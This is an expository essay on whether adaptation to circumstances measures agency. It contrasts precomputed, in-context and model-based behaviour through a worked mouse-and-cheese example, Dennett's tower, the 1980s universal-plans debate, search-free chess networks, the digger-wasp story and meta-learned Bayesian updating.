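# Is adaptation to circumstances a good measure of agency?

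## Three ways to fit behaviour to a situation

Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal through its own actions. Biologists, philosophers, economists and computer scientists apply the word to bacteria, people, firms and software, and they disagree about what else agency requires. Adaptation is a common candidate. A commuter who still gets to work by another road when the usual one is closed seems to show agency in a way that a stone rolling to the bottom of a hill does not.

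Behaviour can fit a situation for three different reasons. Some systems have responses that evolution, training or a designer fixed in advance, some adjust as they gather experience, and some use a model of the world to work out what to do. Anyone who uses adaptation to measure agency has to know which of these is happening, and this is often hard to tell from behaviour alone.

### Agency and intelligence

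A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. "Take the umbrella if it looks like rain" is a policy, and so is a neural network that turns each frame of a video game into a button press. A goal is an outcome that a system favours over others, and goal-directedness means acting as if trying to bring about such an outcome. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reduces this to breaking a symmetry, meaning that a goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing.

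Many authors treat goal-directedness as the core of agency. Some equate the two, including MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, add further conditions. They use an account from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal.

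Intelligence is separate from agency. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe it as a flexible capacity for solving problems across a wide array of environments. A system can have some agency and very little intelligence. Their example of a modest agent is a sponge larva, which cannot plan and has only the precursor of a nervous system, yet swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. Conversely, a language model that has learned only to reproduce the distribution of human text may be able to solve many problems, but according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, it has no goal until its developers add one by further training.

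This matters for measurement because a system that scores low on a task may have been unable to do it, or may have been able to but not used its abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) names capability as a confounder for this reason. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two cases. It defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has for a given goal, estimates the capabilities from subtasks, and checks whether the model uses them on the full task. Most of the models in the study only partly did.

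Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, argue that benchmarks for AI agents mix up the two quantities by scoring reasoning, tool choice and completion rates. They propose scoring agency by how rigid a system's preferences are, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They have not yet tested this proposal experimentally.

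Agency and intelligence may still affect each other. Chai and Railton argue that they evolved together, because a creature that acts on its expectations learns by finding out when they are wrong. Agency and intelligence can still be measured separately, just as height and weight grow together but need different instruments. Whether either one requires the other is less clear, and Abel and colleagues say the relationship is not yet well understood.

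### Four senses of "adapting"

People use "adapts to the situation" to mean at least four different things, and the example of a household thermostat is enough to distinguish them.

An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm. It adapts by responding, which means that its output depends on its input, but it doesn't learn. A more expensive model also records when people come home and shifts its heating hours to match. This model learns, because experience changes the rule by which it responds.

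Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit and leaves the wiring unchanged. The ordinary thermostat keeps switching the unit on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The learning model probably does the same, since it learns people's hours but not what its own switch does. Both lack counterfactual adaptation, the property of a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. Watching either thermostat run a working heater would never reveal this, because the property concerns what would happen under a change that has not occurred.

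The third way is to compute the response on the spot. For example, a heating controller might store an estimate of how fast the house loses heat and, every few minutes, calculate the cheapest way to have the kitchen warm by seven. It may have learned nothing since it was made. If the stored estimate is wrong, it will keep calculating the wrong schedule indefinitely.

A person usually does all four of these things, which is probably why the word covers them all. Whether bare responding counts as adaptive depends partly on the observer's frame. A fixed map from inputs to actions is adaptive if any change of output qualifies, but not if the map itself has to change.

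### The mouse and three kinds of system

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make such differences exact with a very small world. A mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it chose to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not.

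If slipping and the position of the cheese are independent, there are two ways to succeed after choosing right. Either the mouse arrives on the right and the cheese is there, or the mouse slips left and the cheese happens to be on the left:

- choosing right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70
- choosing left: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

The gap between the two is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), here 0.40, so right is better when p and q are both above or both below one half. If the cheese moves so that q = 0.1, left is better. If instead the ice gets so bad that p = 0.25, left is also better, because the mouse now usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it aimed for. If both changes happen, right is better again.

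Three quite different mice could all be going right in this world.

One has a precomputed policy. Breeding or training gave it the rule "go right", and nothing that happens in the squares changes that rule. It finds the cheese 70% of the time. If q drops to 0.1, it still goes right and finds the cheese 30% of the time. A precomputed policy can be less crude than this and respond to many inputs, but the rule doesn't change while the system acts.

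Another mouse is an in-context adapter. Its wiring is fixed too, but its choice depends on a memory of recent trials. The simplest version repeats its last choice if that choice led to cheese and switches if it did not. When q falls to 0.1, this mouse shifts towards the left without being retrained. But it also switches after bad luck. In the original world it settles into choosing right on 70% of trials and left on 30%, so it finds cheese at a rate of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which is worse than the mouse with the fixed habit. After the cheese moves it settles at 0.58 again, which is far better than the fixed habit. A longer memory would reduce the loss while the world stays the same, but the mouse would take longer to switch after a change.

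The last is a model-based agent. It holds estimates of p and q, does the two sums above and chooses the action with the larger result. If it sees that the cheese has moved, it goes left on the next trial, without needing a run of failures first. If it gets no sign of the move, its estimates don't change, and at first it does just as badly as the mouse with the fixed habit.

### Two published orderings

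Others have ranked the ways of adapting. The best-known ranking is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "Tower of Generate-and-Test", which has four floors and appears in *Kinds of Minds*. Darwinian creatures have the behaviour they were born with; variation produces many designs, and selection keeps the ones that survive. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions, and built-in reinforcers make the successful ones more likely next time. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, carry information about the world that lets them reject the worst options before trying any. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, take tools for thinking from their culture, above all words. The creatures on each floor are a subset of those on the floor below, so humans belong on all four.

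In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) calls the four creatures caricatures and describes cases that fall between them. For example, a rat that gets sick once after eating a new food will avoid that smell afterwards. It learns without the repeated bad experiences of a Skinnerian creature, but it has no general model of food and poison, and a misleading smell easily fools it.

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, inserts another type, the Humean creature, which learns that one event predicts another without trying any action, as Pavlov's dogs learned that the bell came before food. In the survey of invertebrate learning he relies on, every group known to learn from reward can also learn this way, but the reverse does not hold. To that extent, the evidence fits a tower in which each type has the abilities of those below it. He is less sure that experiments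 can cleanly separate the two kinds of learning, because an animal that repeats a rewarded action may only have learned that the experience of performing it predicts food.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo started from Dennett's idea and arrived at six levels. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Agency*, a series of posts, treats them as families of algorithms, each costlier than the last and more general:

1. Respond to inputs in the way that worked for one's ancestors.
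2. Do what has worked for oneself, using memory and a reward signal.
3. Do what has worked for similar others in similar situations.
4. Imagine several plans and carry out the one that turns out best in imagination.
5. Learn from experience how to think, for instance how many options to consider and for how long.
6. Learn how to think by imitating others or by imagining how other ways of thinking would turn out.

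He expects real systems to switch between levels. People plan their first attempts at brushing their teeth and later do it on autopilot.

Neither ladder matches the three mice. The lower floors of Dennett's tower classify creatures by how they got their rule, while the division into precomputed, in-context and model-based behaviour classifies systems by what happens while they act. A neural network that learned by reward has a Skinnerian history, but once its parameters are frozen it behaves like a Darwinian creature. Dennett agrees with Skinner that it makes little difference whether the shaping happened over generations or within one life, but it could make a large difference to whether the network itself is an agent.

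No floor of Dennett's tower matches the in-context adapter exactly. It comes closest to Skinnerian creatures and to Kokotajlo's second level, but Dennett describes reinforcement as rewiring the creature, whereas in-context adaptation does not change the wiring. "Popperian" is also broader than "model-based". Dennett counts a crawling infant's inborn fear of a sheet of glass over a drop as a Popperian filter, although the infant need not calculate any consequences. Under the three-way division used here, that fear would be a precomputed response.

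The ladders also order abilities differently. Learning from others is at the top of Dennett's tower but below planning in Kokotajlo's list. This affects how language models are ranked. MacDermott and colleagues put them on the Gregorian floor, because a prompt can teach them things and because they learned so much from human writing. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) grades systems separately on how they generate actions, represent outcomes and adapt. It gives a language model the lowest adaptation grade of any system that adapts at all, below a robotic gripper that updates its own grasping policy. Both judgements concern models older than today's, but newer models would not settle the matter, because the first ranking is based on learning from other people and the second on changing one's own parameters.

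### Three claims

The literature contains three claims about adaptation, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

The most modest claim is that adaptation shows whether a system is an agent at all. Kenton and colleagues define agents causally, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Abel and colleagues treat adaptation as one of four necessary conditions for agency, so failing a test of adaptation would rule agency out, but a system that passed would still have to meet the other three conditions.

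A stronger claim is that more adaptation means more agency. MacDermott and colleagues hold that adaptation comes in degrees. They discuss eight dimensions of agency, and four are aspects of adaptation: how quickly the system adapts, how effectively it adapts, the range of changes in the environment it can cope with, and the range of goals it can switch to. The other four are the number of options open to the system, its influence, the coherence of its goals, and self-preservation.

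*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) also grades agency, by how little instruction a system needs to reach a goal, how directly it affects the world, how goal-directed it is and how far ahead it plans. Adaptation is not one of these criteria, and a system with a fixed policy could in principle score well on all four. Chai and Railton doubt that a single scale makes sense. They describe each agent as a point in a space of capacities such as representation, planning, learning and autonomy. If they are right, a system that adapts more ranks higher on one dimension, but it may have no more agency overall than a system that ranks higher on another.

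The last claim is that more adaptation means more intelligence. This follows naturally from defining intelligence as flexibility. Chai and Railton say that the more an agent's responses are wired in, the less it can adjust to changing circumstances, but they grant that wired-in behaviour takes few resources and works well where circumstances recur. The mouse that switches after every failure is a problem for the simple form of the claim, because it adapts more than the mouse with the fixed habit but gets less cheese while the world stays the same. A defender can answer that intelligence concerns performance over many worlds, not just the present one. But that requires specifying which worlds count and how often each comes up, and the ranking of the mice depends on those choices.

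## Policies computed in advance

When the cheese moves to the left, the mouse with the fixed habit keeps going right, and its success rate falls from 0.70 to 0.30. The rate stays at 0.30 for as long as the cheese stays on the left, because the failures don't change anything in the mouse.

Whether this is a bad policy depends on how often the cheese moves. Suppose q is 0.9 for a fraction f of the time and 0.1 for the rest. The fixed mouse then averages 0.3 + 0.4f. The mouse that switches after every failure gets about 0.58 whether q is 0.9 or 0.1, so the fixed mouse does better when f is above 0.7.

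A precomputed policy can also cope with the cheese's move if one of its inputs reveals the move. Suppose a lamp always lights up on the side where the cheese is more likely to be. A mouse born with the rule "go to the lit side" finds the cheese 70% of the time both before and after the move, without learning anything. But the lamp doesn't show changes in the ice, so the rule can't adjust if the ice worsens to p = 0.25. The mouse then usually slips away from the lit side, and its success rate falls to 30%.

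### Tables, rules and networks

The most literal precomputed policy is a lookup table in which each row gives the action for one situation. The mouse with the lamp needs two rows. The table grows exponentially with the number of observations the response depends on. If a system can make 10 different observations at each step, it needs 10 rows to respond to the latest observation, 100 to respond to the last two, and 10^20 to respond to the last 20. At one byte per row, 10^20 rows would fill a hundred million one-terabyte drives.

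Over a fixed number of steps, a large enough table can in principle reproduce the behaviour of any system that always responds in the same way to the same history, even one that learns or plans. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies in such a table. So a behavioural test of limited length can't rule out a lookup table unless the tester also considers how large the table would have to be.

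Most useful policies don't need all those rows. After 20 trials, the mouse that switches after failure could have met any of 2^20 (about a million) sequences of success and failure. But its next choice depends only on its last choice and whether that choice led to cheese, so four rows are enough. Rules also save space. A thermostat's rule "switch on below 19 degrees" replaces a separate row for every temperature. A reflex is a rule built into a body, where a stimulus triggers a response. Reflexes can form chains, in which each action produces the stimulus for the next.

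A trained network is a third form, and nobody has to write its rules. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs are good on many example situations. The network then turns an observation into an action through a fixed series of arithmetic steps, without searching through possible futures. It can be far smaller than a table covering the same observations. There are about 10^17,000 possible greyscale pictures of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades, and a network with a few million parameters gives an output for each.

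A policy compressed into a rule or a network also always produces an answer, even in situations that nobody prepared for, where a table would have no row. That answer may be good if the new situation resembles the old ones in the right respects. A compact policy can therefore look adaptive in situations its designer never considered, even though it doesn't change.

### The dispute over universal plans

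In the 1980s, AI researchers argued about how well a robot could act using only responses computed in advance. A classical planner worked out a sequence of actions leading from the present state to the goal, and an unexpected event along the way could make the rest of the sequence useless. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed the "universal plan", which assigns an action to every possible state. The robot checks the state after each step and takes the action assigned to it. In his example, a baby keeps knocking over the blocks a robot is stacking, and the plan has an action for every arrangement that results.

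In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) objected that such a plan would be far too big to store. Suppose a robot has n independent on-off sensors and only has to decide whether to act in each of the 2^n possible situations. There are then 2^(2^n) possible universal plans. A circuit with g logic gates, each of 16 possible types, has 2g + 1 connections, each of which can come from any gate or sensor, so there are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1) different circuits. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans don't fit into any circuit of that size. Setting the two numbers equal shows that some plans need at least about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors, 20 million for 30 and 15 billion for 40.

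This is a claim about a typical plan drawn from all possible plans, and Ginsberg accepted that the plan someone actually wants might be much smaller. But he thought Schoppers needed to argue for this and hadn't. His two hard cases were stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", where there are more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements to deal with, and chess, where moving one piece by one square can completely change which move is best.

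He also returned to the example of the baby. If the baby kept moving the first block while he fetched the second, he wouldn't go on putting it back forever. He might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and his decision would depend on many details, such as whose baby it was.

Ginsberg had no objection to preparing for likely contingencies. He thought approximate universal plans were fine for walking or playing a video game, because they are fast. But he complained that an agent with such a plan can't easily do better by thinking harder, and he suggested that the ability to do so separates cognitive from noncognitive behaviour.

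Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument would also rule out vision. The argument is that an arbitrary function of many inputs needs an exponentially large circuit, and an image has many pixels. Vision is possible because images have structure, and Chapman expected the relation between perception and action to have structure too. To illustrate this, he wrote Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of lettered blocks, a task that includes the fruitcake problem as a special case. He ran it with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements, and it acts correctly in all of them with a decision circuit of 152 gates.

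Blockhead can be so small because it ignores almost everything. It keeps a few markers on the image, such as one on the block to copy next and one on the top of the new stack. If other blocks are on top of one it needs, it moves them to the table without representing which blocks they are.

Blockhead is a good answer to the claim that the fruitcake problem needs a huge plan, but its 152 gates don't include the visual system, which can find a block with a given letter anywhere in the scene. The visual system also had direct access to the simulated blocks, so it didn't have to recognise them in pixels. Ginsberg had already accepted that a plan could be small if something else first converted the sensor readings into a convenient form. Still, most of Blockhead's visual operations are general-purpose, so the visual system wasn't simply solving the stacking problem itself. The markers also give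 Blockhead a small memory, so its actions don't depend only on its present sensor readings. Chapman acknowledged that Pengi, the more serious program he and Philip Agre had built along the same lines, worked in only one domain, didn't improve with practice and couldn't detect some kinds of novelty.

Schoppers (1989) defended a more moderate position in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, describing universal plans as stored reactions for classes of situations, which take up more space but save time when the robot has to respond. Schoppers (1994) reported in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* that a world of N blocks has roughly N^N states, but his universal plans for it grow only in proportion to N^3. For nine blocks, these expressions come to about 387 million and 729. The plans are smaller because their rules use variables, so a single rule such as "if anything is on top of the block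 you need, remove it" covers every pair of blocks.

*On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Backstrom, 1996) proves, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, that not every problem in a certain class has a universal plan that is compact, fast and able to reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable. The class includes problems whose solutions are all short. Since this is a worst-case result, Blockhead could still handle its own problem easily.

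They also showed that the difficulty disappears if one gives up either speed or compactness. A huge decision tree can store the right action for every state and retrieve it quickly. A small program can instead compute the shortest plan from the current state, take its first step, discard the rest and repeat. It has to be the shortest plan, because a program that accepts any workable plan might do and undo the same step forever. The small program is slow, but it still assigns an action to every state, so it counts as a universal plan under the definition. A precomputed policy and a model-based agent can therefore implement the same mapping from states to actions, and differ only in when they compute the actions.

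### Direct and amortised optimisation

Machine learning has terms for this difference in timing. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, defines direct optimisation as searching for the best response to a problem when the problem arrives, and amortised optimisation as learning a mapping from problems to solutions in advance and then applying it. Building up the examples and training on them takes a lot of work, but each later use takes little, so the initial work is spread over many uses.

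One of the readers who commented on the post suggested a simple way to write the two down. For a problem x, a set of possible responses A and a loss L that measures how bad a response is:

- direct: g(x) = the y in A that minimises L(y), where L depends on the problem x
- amortised: g(x) = f_φ(x), with φ chosen beforehand to minimise the average of L(y, f_φ(x)) over a dataset of problems x and good solutions y

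In the first line the minimisation is repeated for every x, whereas in the second it happens once, during training, and adjusts φ, the parameters of the network f.

Millidge's own formulas come from Bayesian statistics, where the problem is to find a probability distribution that explains some data:

- direct: θ* = argmin_θ KL[q(θ; x) || p(x, θ)]
- amortised: θ* = argmin_φ E[L(θ*, f_φ(x))]

Here argmin means "the value that minimises", KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and E is an average over the dataset. The same reader objected that the direct formula compares a distribution over θ with a joint distribution over x and θ. The mismatch is mostly harmless, because for a fixed x it adds only a constant, which doesn't move the minimum. The objection to the amortised formula is fairer, because the minimisation gives network parameters φ but the left side calls the result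 θ*.

In the mouse example, a trained network and a direct optimiser can make different choices. Suppose someone trains a network on many versions of the three squares, each with its values of p and q and the correct choice, but p is above one half in all of them. The network could get every example right by ignoring p and learning to go to the side where the cheese usually was in training. If it is then given p = 0.25 and q = 0.9, it goes right and succeeds 30% of the time. A direct optimiser calculates the better choice from the same two numbers, goes left and succeeds 70% of the time. A different network might have learned the right rule from the same examples, but nothing in the training would have favoured that rule.

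Millidge generalises from cases like this that, with unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best solution to the problem, whereas an amortised one finds the best fit to its dataset of solutions. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a great deal of computing time, but one that relies on amortisation has to be trained on millions of games. But search takes far more computation when there are many possible actions, outcomes are random or part of the situation is hidden.

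One commenter on the post objected that people can use computation to generate more training examples. With enough computation, the dataset could cover unusual situations too, which would make the contrast at the limit much weaker. Another doubted Millidge's claim that a network with a fixed number of steps is poorly suited to searching internally, on the grounds that nobody knows what architecture a search requires. That commenter took language models' success at imitating goal-seeking people as a sign that the models do something close to search. Someone else replied that training on such a scale could produce many rules of thumb that look goal-directed without any search. The models' behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

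Direct and amortised optimisation are better treated as ends of a spectrum. The Go program AlphaGo searches through possible moves, but it uses a learned policy to choose which moves to look at and a learned estimate of who is winning to avoid playing every line to the end. Without these, the search would be far too slow. People also mix the two, acting largely on habit in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy for it. A developer with a model that scores the quality of text can use it to train a language model to write good answers at the first attempt, or can leave the language model alone, have it write a hundred answers and keep the one with the highest score. The developer could also train the language model a little and generate ten answers, so any line between amortised and direct optimisation would be arbitrary.

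### Chess without search

Chess was one of the cases where Ginsberg saw no reason to expect a compact universal plan. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, came close to testing this. For positions from 10 million games, they used Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The network scores every legal move once, without working out any replies, and the program plays the highest-scoring one. Against human players on the website Lichess, it reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

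So a policy small enough to fit on a laptop can play strong chess in positions that never came up in training. But the network was still weaker than the engine it learned from, so it doesn't show that chess has a small perfect plan. Its only input is the current board, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow the opponent to claim a draw. Giving it ten minutes instead of a second doesn't improve its move, which is the limitation Ginsberg complained of in approximate plans.

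*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) matched the strength of such networks with about a thirtieth of the computation, largely by improving how the network represents the relations between squares. Other researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside a chess network, so it is now less certain that the phrase "without search" is accurate. No search happens outside the network when it plays, but Stockfish did a great deal of search beforehand to label the training positions.

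### The wasp at the burrow

The standard example of a precomputed policy is the burrow routine of a digger wasp of the genus Sphex. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual telling, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Dennett used the story for decades, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

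In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre reported forty repetitions with one wasp, but also that wasps in another colony of the same species pulled the cricket straight in after two or three trials. The second result was already missing when the anecdote reached cognitive science.

Later observers also got mixed results. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp over several days. In each trial they described, she repeated the routine a few times, at most seven, before taking her prey straight in. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends found that wasps of a related genus repeated it up to twenty times before stopping. Walter Teschner found a limit of three or four repetitions in another species.

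In the largest test in Keijzer's review, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten broke the pattern and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful because prey pulled in backwards easily gets stuck. Teschner had noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn around inside the burrow, so for them it isn't a superfluous check.

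The story is therefore a poor description of digger wasps, let alone of insects in general. But the corrected record doesn't show that the wasps that broke the pattern were planning, or even learning. An inborn rule such as "inspect again if the prey has moved, but after several failures take it straight in" would produce the same behaviour and require only a memory of recent failures. Conversely, the fact that twelve wasps repeated an inspection fifteen times doesn't show that they were incapable of anything else, if repeating it was usually worth the effort.

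The behavior of one of Teschner's wasps is harder to explain with a simple rule. She had dug her burrow on a steep sandy slope, and her caterpillar slid away six times while she was turning to grab it. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle, dragged it to a point above the entrance and held it back with her legs while she turned. Her ancestors may have met the same problem often enough for the solution to have evolved, or she may have worked it out on the slope. We can't tell which from a single observation.

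## Fixed networks that adapt within an episode

A digger wasp could stop repeating her inspection using only an inborn rule and a memory of recent failures. Neural networks can combine a fixed rule with memory on a far larger scale. After training, a network with frozen parameters can still get better at a task that is new to it. This is in-context adaptation, which the mouse that switches after every failure also shows. It makes it harder to say what a fixed policy is.

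### How a frozen network learns

One way to build such a network is memory-based meta-learning, in which a developer trains a network with a memory on many tasks, so that it learns how to learn new tasks of the same sort. Training repeats a cycle:

1. The training program picks a task at random from a large family, for example a pair of slot machines with unknown chances of paying out.
2. The network works on the task for an episode of, say, 20 steps. At each step it receives the latest observation, its own last action and the reward, and it updates its memory.
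3. The training program adjusts the parameters to improve the network's results over whole episodes, including the early steps, when the network couldn't yet know which task it had.
4. The memory returns to its starting state, and the program picks another task.

Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed and the network just works through episodes. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, write the network as two functions:

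- output: y_t = f_w(x_t, s_(t−1))
- memory: s_t = g_w(x_t, s_(t−1))

Here x is the input, y the output, s the memory and w the parameters. The parameters stay fixed but the memory changes, so the same input can produce different outputs at different points in an episode. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, keeps the recent history itself in its context and uses it at each step.

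In 2016, two groups applied this recipe to reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward. Duan and colleagues called their version RL², and Wang and colleagues called theirs learning to reinforcement learn. In algorithm distillation, from 2022, developers instead train a transformer on recorded histories of other programs learning from reward, and the transformer then improves in its own context in a similar way. In 2023, DeepMind's AdA applied the approach to a vast range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world.

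Memory limits how much a system can learn this way. According to *Iterative Amortized Inference*, most such methods struggle with large datasets because the amount of task data they can take in during use is limited, for example by the size of the context. The paper proposes processing the data in small batches and refining the solution after each one.

### Why training leads to Bayesian updating

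Bayesian updating means starting with a probability for each hypothesis, then raising or lowering it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the observations. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that memory-based meta-learning pushes a network towards this behaviour, although nobody programs it in.

The argument is simplest for a network that only makes predictions. Training looks for the parameters w that minimise

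- E_θ E_x [ −Σ_t log π_w(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)) ]

where θ is the task, x_1, x_2 and so on are the observations it produces, and π_w is the probability the network gave to each observation before seeing it. The penalty is small if the network expected what came next and large if it didn't. The two averages run over tasks, weighted by how often training picks them, and over the observations each task can produce.

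The network never sees θ. After a given history it has to make the same prediction whichever task it is in, and the prediction with the lowest average penalty is

- π(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_1, …, x_(t−1)) · P(x_t | θ, x_1, …, x_(t−1))

This is exactly the Bayesian prediction, an average of the predictions under each task, weighted by how probable the task is given the observations so far.

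A network can arrive at this without being told Bayes' rule, as the mouse example shows. Suppose training uses 1,000 worlds, and the cheese is usually on the right (q = 0.9) in 900 of them and usually on the left (q = 0.1) in the other 100. On the first trial, the cheese turns up on the left in about 90 worlds of each kind, so the two kinds are equally common after one sighting on the left. If the second sighting is on the left too, about 9 worlds of the first kind remain and 81 of the second. A network that fits what tends to come next after each history will make Bayesian predictions, because the training examples already contain the kinds of world in the right proportions. Ortega and colleagues call such data Bayes-filtered. In effect, training turns a hard problem of inference into curve fitting, and the network amortises the inference.

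### The learning mouse

A mouse with this training starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the cheese is usually on the right. After each trial it sees where the cheese was, whether or not it got any. A sighting on the left is nine times as likely if the cheese is usually on the left, so one such sighting makes the odds even. A second makes them 9 to 1 for the left, and the mouse switches. After R sightings on the right and L on the left,

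- odds for the right = 9^(1 + R − L)

The mouse therefore only has to remember one number, R − L. It goes left if L is ahead by two or more and otherwise goes right, including when the odds are even and both sides are equally good. R − L is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that keeps everything in the past that matters for the choice. Ortega and colleagues describe the memory of a trained network as a machine that moves from one such summary to another.

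This mouse does very well if the world stays the same. If the cheese is usually on the right, the chance that the mouse ever chooses left is (1/9)^2, or 1 in 81. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse takes 2.5 trials on average to switch. Either way, it ends up finding cheese 70% of the time, compared with 58% for the mouse that switches after every failure.

The mouse never needs to explore, because it sees where the cheese was whatever it does. A gambler with two slot machines learns only about the one she plays, so she sometimes has to give up a likely win to find out about the other. Control engineers met the same problem around 1960. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes the idea of "dual control" from that time, in which a controller has to probe an uncertain system to learn about it while being cautious enough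 to keep it stable. Too much probing or too much caution makes the result worse. Training a network to maximize total reward over the episode pushes it toward the right balance, because exploring early leads to more reward later.

### Do trained networks do this?

Mikulik and colleagues tested the theory on 14 small tasks whose optimal solutions they could calculate. In ten of them the network had to predict the next observation, and in four it had to choose between two slot machines. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents, and in two illustrated cases they continued to do so for 30 steps. Networks from different training runs behaved differently at first but nearly the same by the end of training.

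For each task, they also trained a second network to translate the trained network's memory states into those of the Bayesian agent, and found that the translated states still produced the right outputs. Translating in the other direction often worked less well, probably because the trained network's memory holds more information than the task requires. For example, the coin tosses heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the Bayesian agent in the same state, since only the counts matter, but may leave the network in two different states. The Bayesian agent's state then has no single correct translation back.

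The match between memory states is weaker evidence than the matching outputs. Even untrained networks often did about as well on the memory measure, perhaps because a large random network ends up in a different state after each history, and a good translator can use those differences.

These tasks are tiny, and Mikulik and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the network being able to represent the best policy and on training finding it. In harder tasks either condition could fail, and usually nobody can calculate the best policy to check whether the network has learned it.

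### Outside the training family

Even if this kind of training works perfectly, the resulting network is optimal only for the family of tasks it trained on. The learning mouse comes from worlds where q never changes. Suppose it spends 50 trials in a world where the cheese is usually on the right, so that R − L is about 40. Then q drops to 0.1. Sightings on the left now outnumber those on the right by 0.8 per trial on average, and the mouse needs a net 42 of them before it switches. That takes about 52 trials, and until then it finds the cheese 30% of the time. If it had spent 500 trials in the old world, it would take about 500 more to switch.

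The mouse that switches after every failure doesn't have this problem. Training on worlds where the cheese sometimes moves would produce a better mouse, one that gives less weight to old sightings, but the developer would have to anticipate that the cheese might move.

Like the mouse with the lamp, the learning mouse can't cope with worse ice. If p was 0.75 in every training world, the mouse had no reason to learn to notice how often it slips, so with p = 0.25 it gets 30% no matter how long the episode lasts. It does learn within an episode, but it can adapt only to the kinds of change that training included.

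### Has the policy changed?

The learning mouse starts every trial in the same middle square, with the same view. On the first trial it goes right, but after two sightings on the left it goes left. Its policy has changed if a policy maps the present observation to an action, but not if a policy maps the whole history to an action. The rule "go left if the left is ahead by two or more sightings, otherwise go right" was true of the mouse before it took a step and will always be true of it. In that sense the learning mouse has a precomputed policy, just like the mouse with the fixed habit.

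One could try to settle this by saying that a system adapts only if its parameters change. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this idea to a 1957 definition by Drenick and Shahbender, under which an adaptive control system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. A frozen network fails that test. But it isn't always clear what counts as a parameter. The "MIT rule", developed by Whitaker and colleagues in 1958, adjusts a controller's setting a while the controller is running:

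- da/dt = −k · e · (∂e/∂a)

Here e is the difference between what the system does and what it should do, and k sets the speed of adjustment. A fixed rule continually changes the setting a. If we call this setting a memory instead of a parameter, the controller has a fixed rule and a changing memory, just as the frozen network does.

In the late 1950s, engineers proposed many definitions of "adaptive", which differed over what adapts, what it adapts to, how fast, and from whose viewpoint. In 1963 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what a system is adaptive to.

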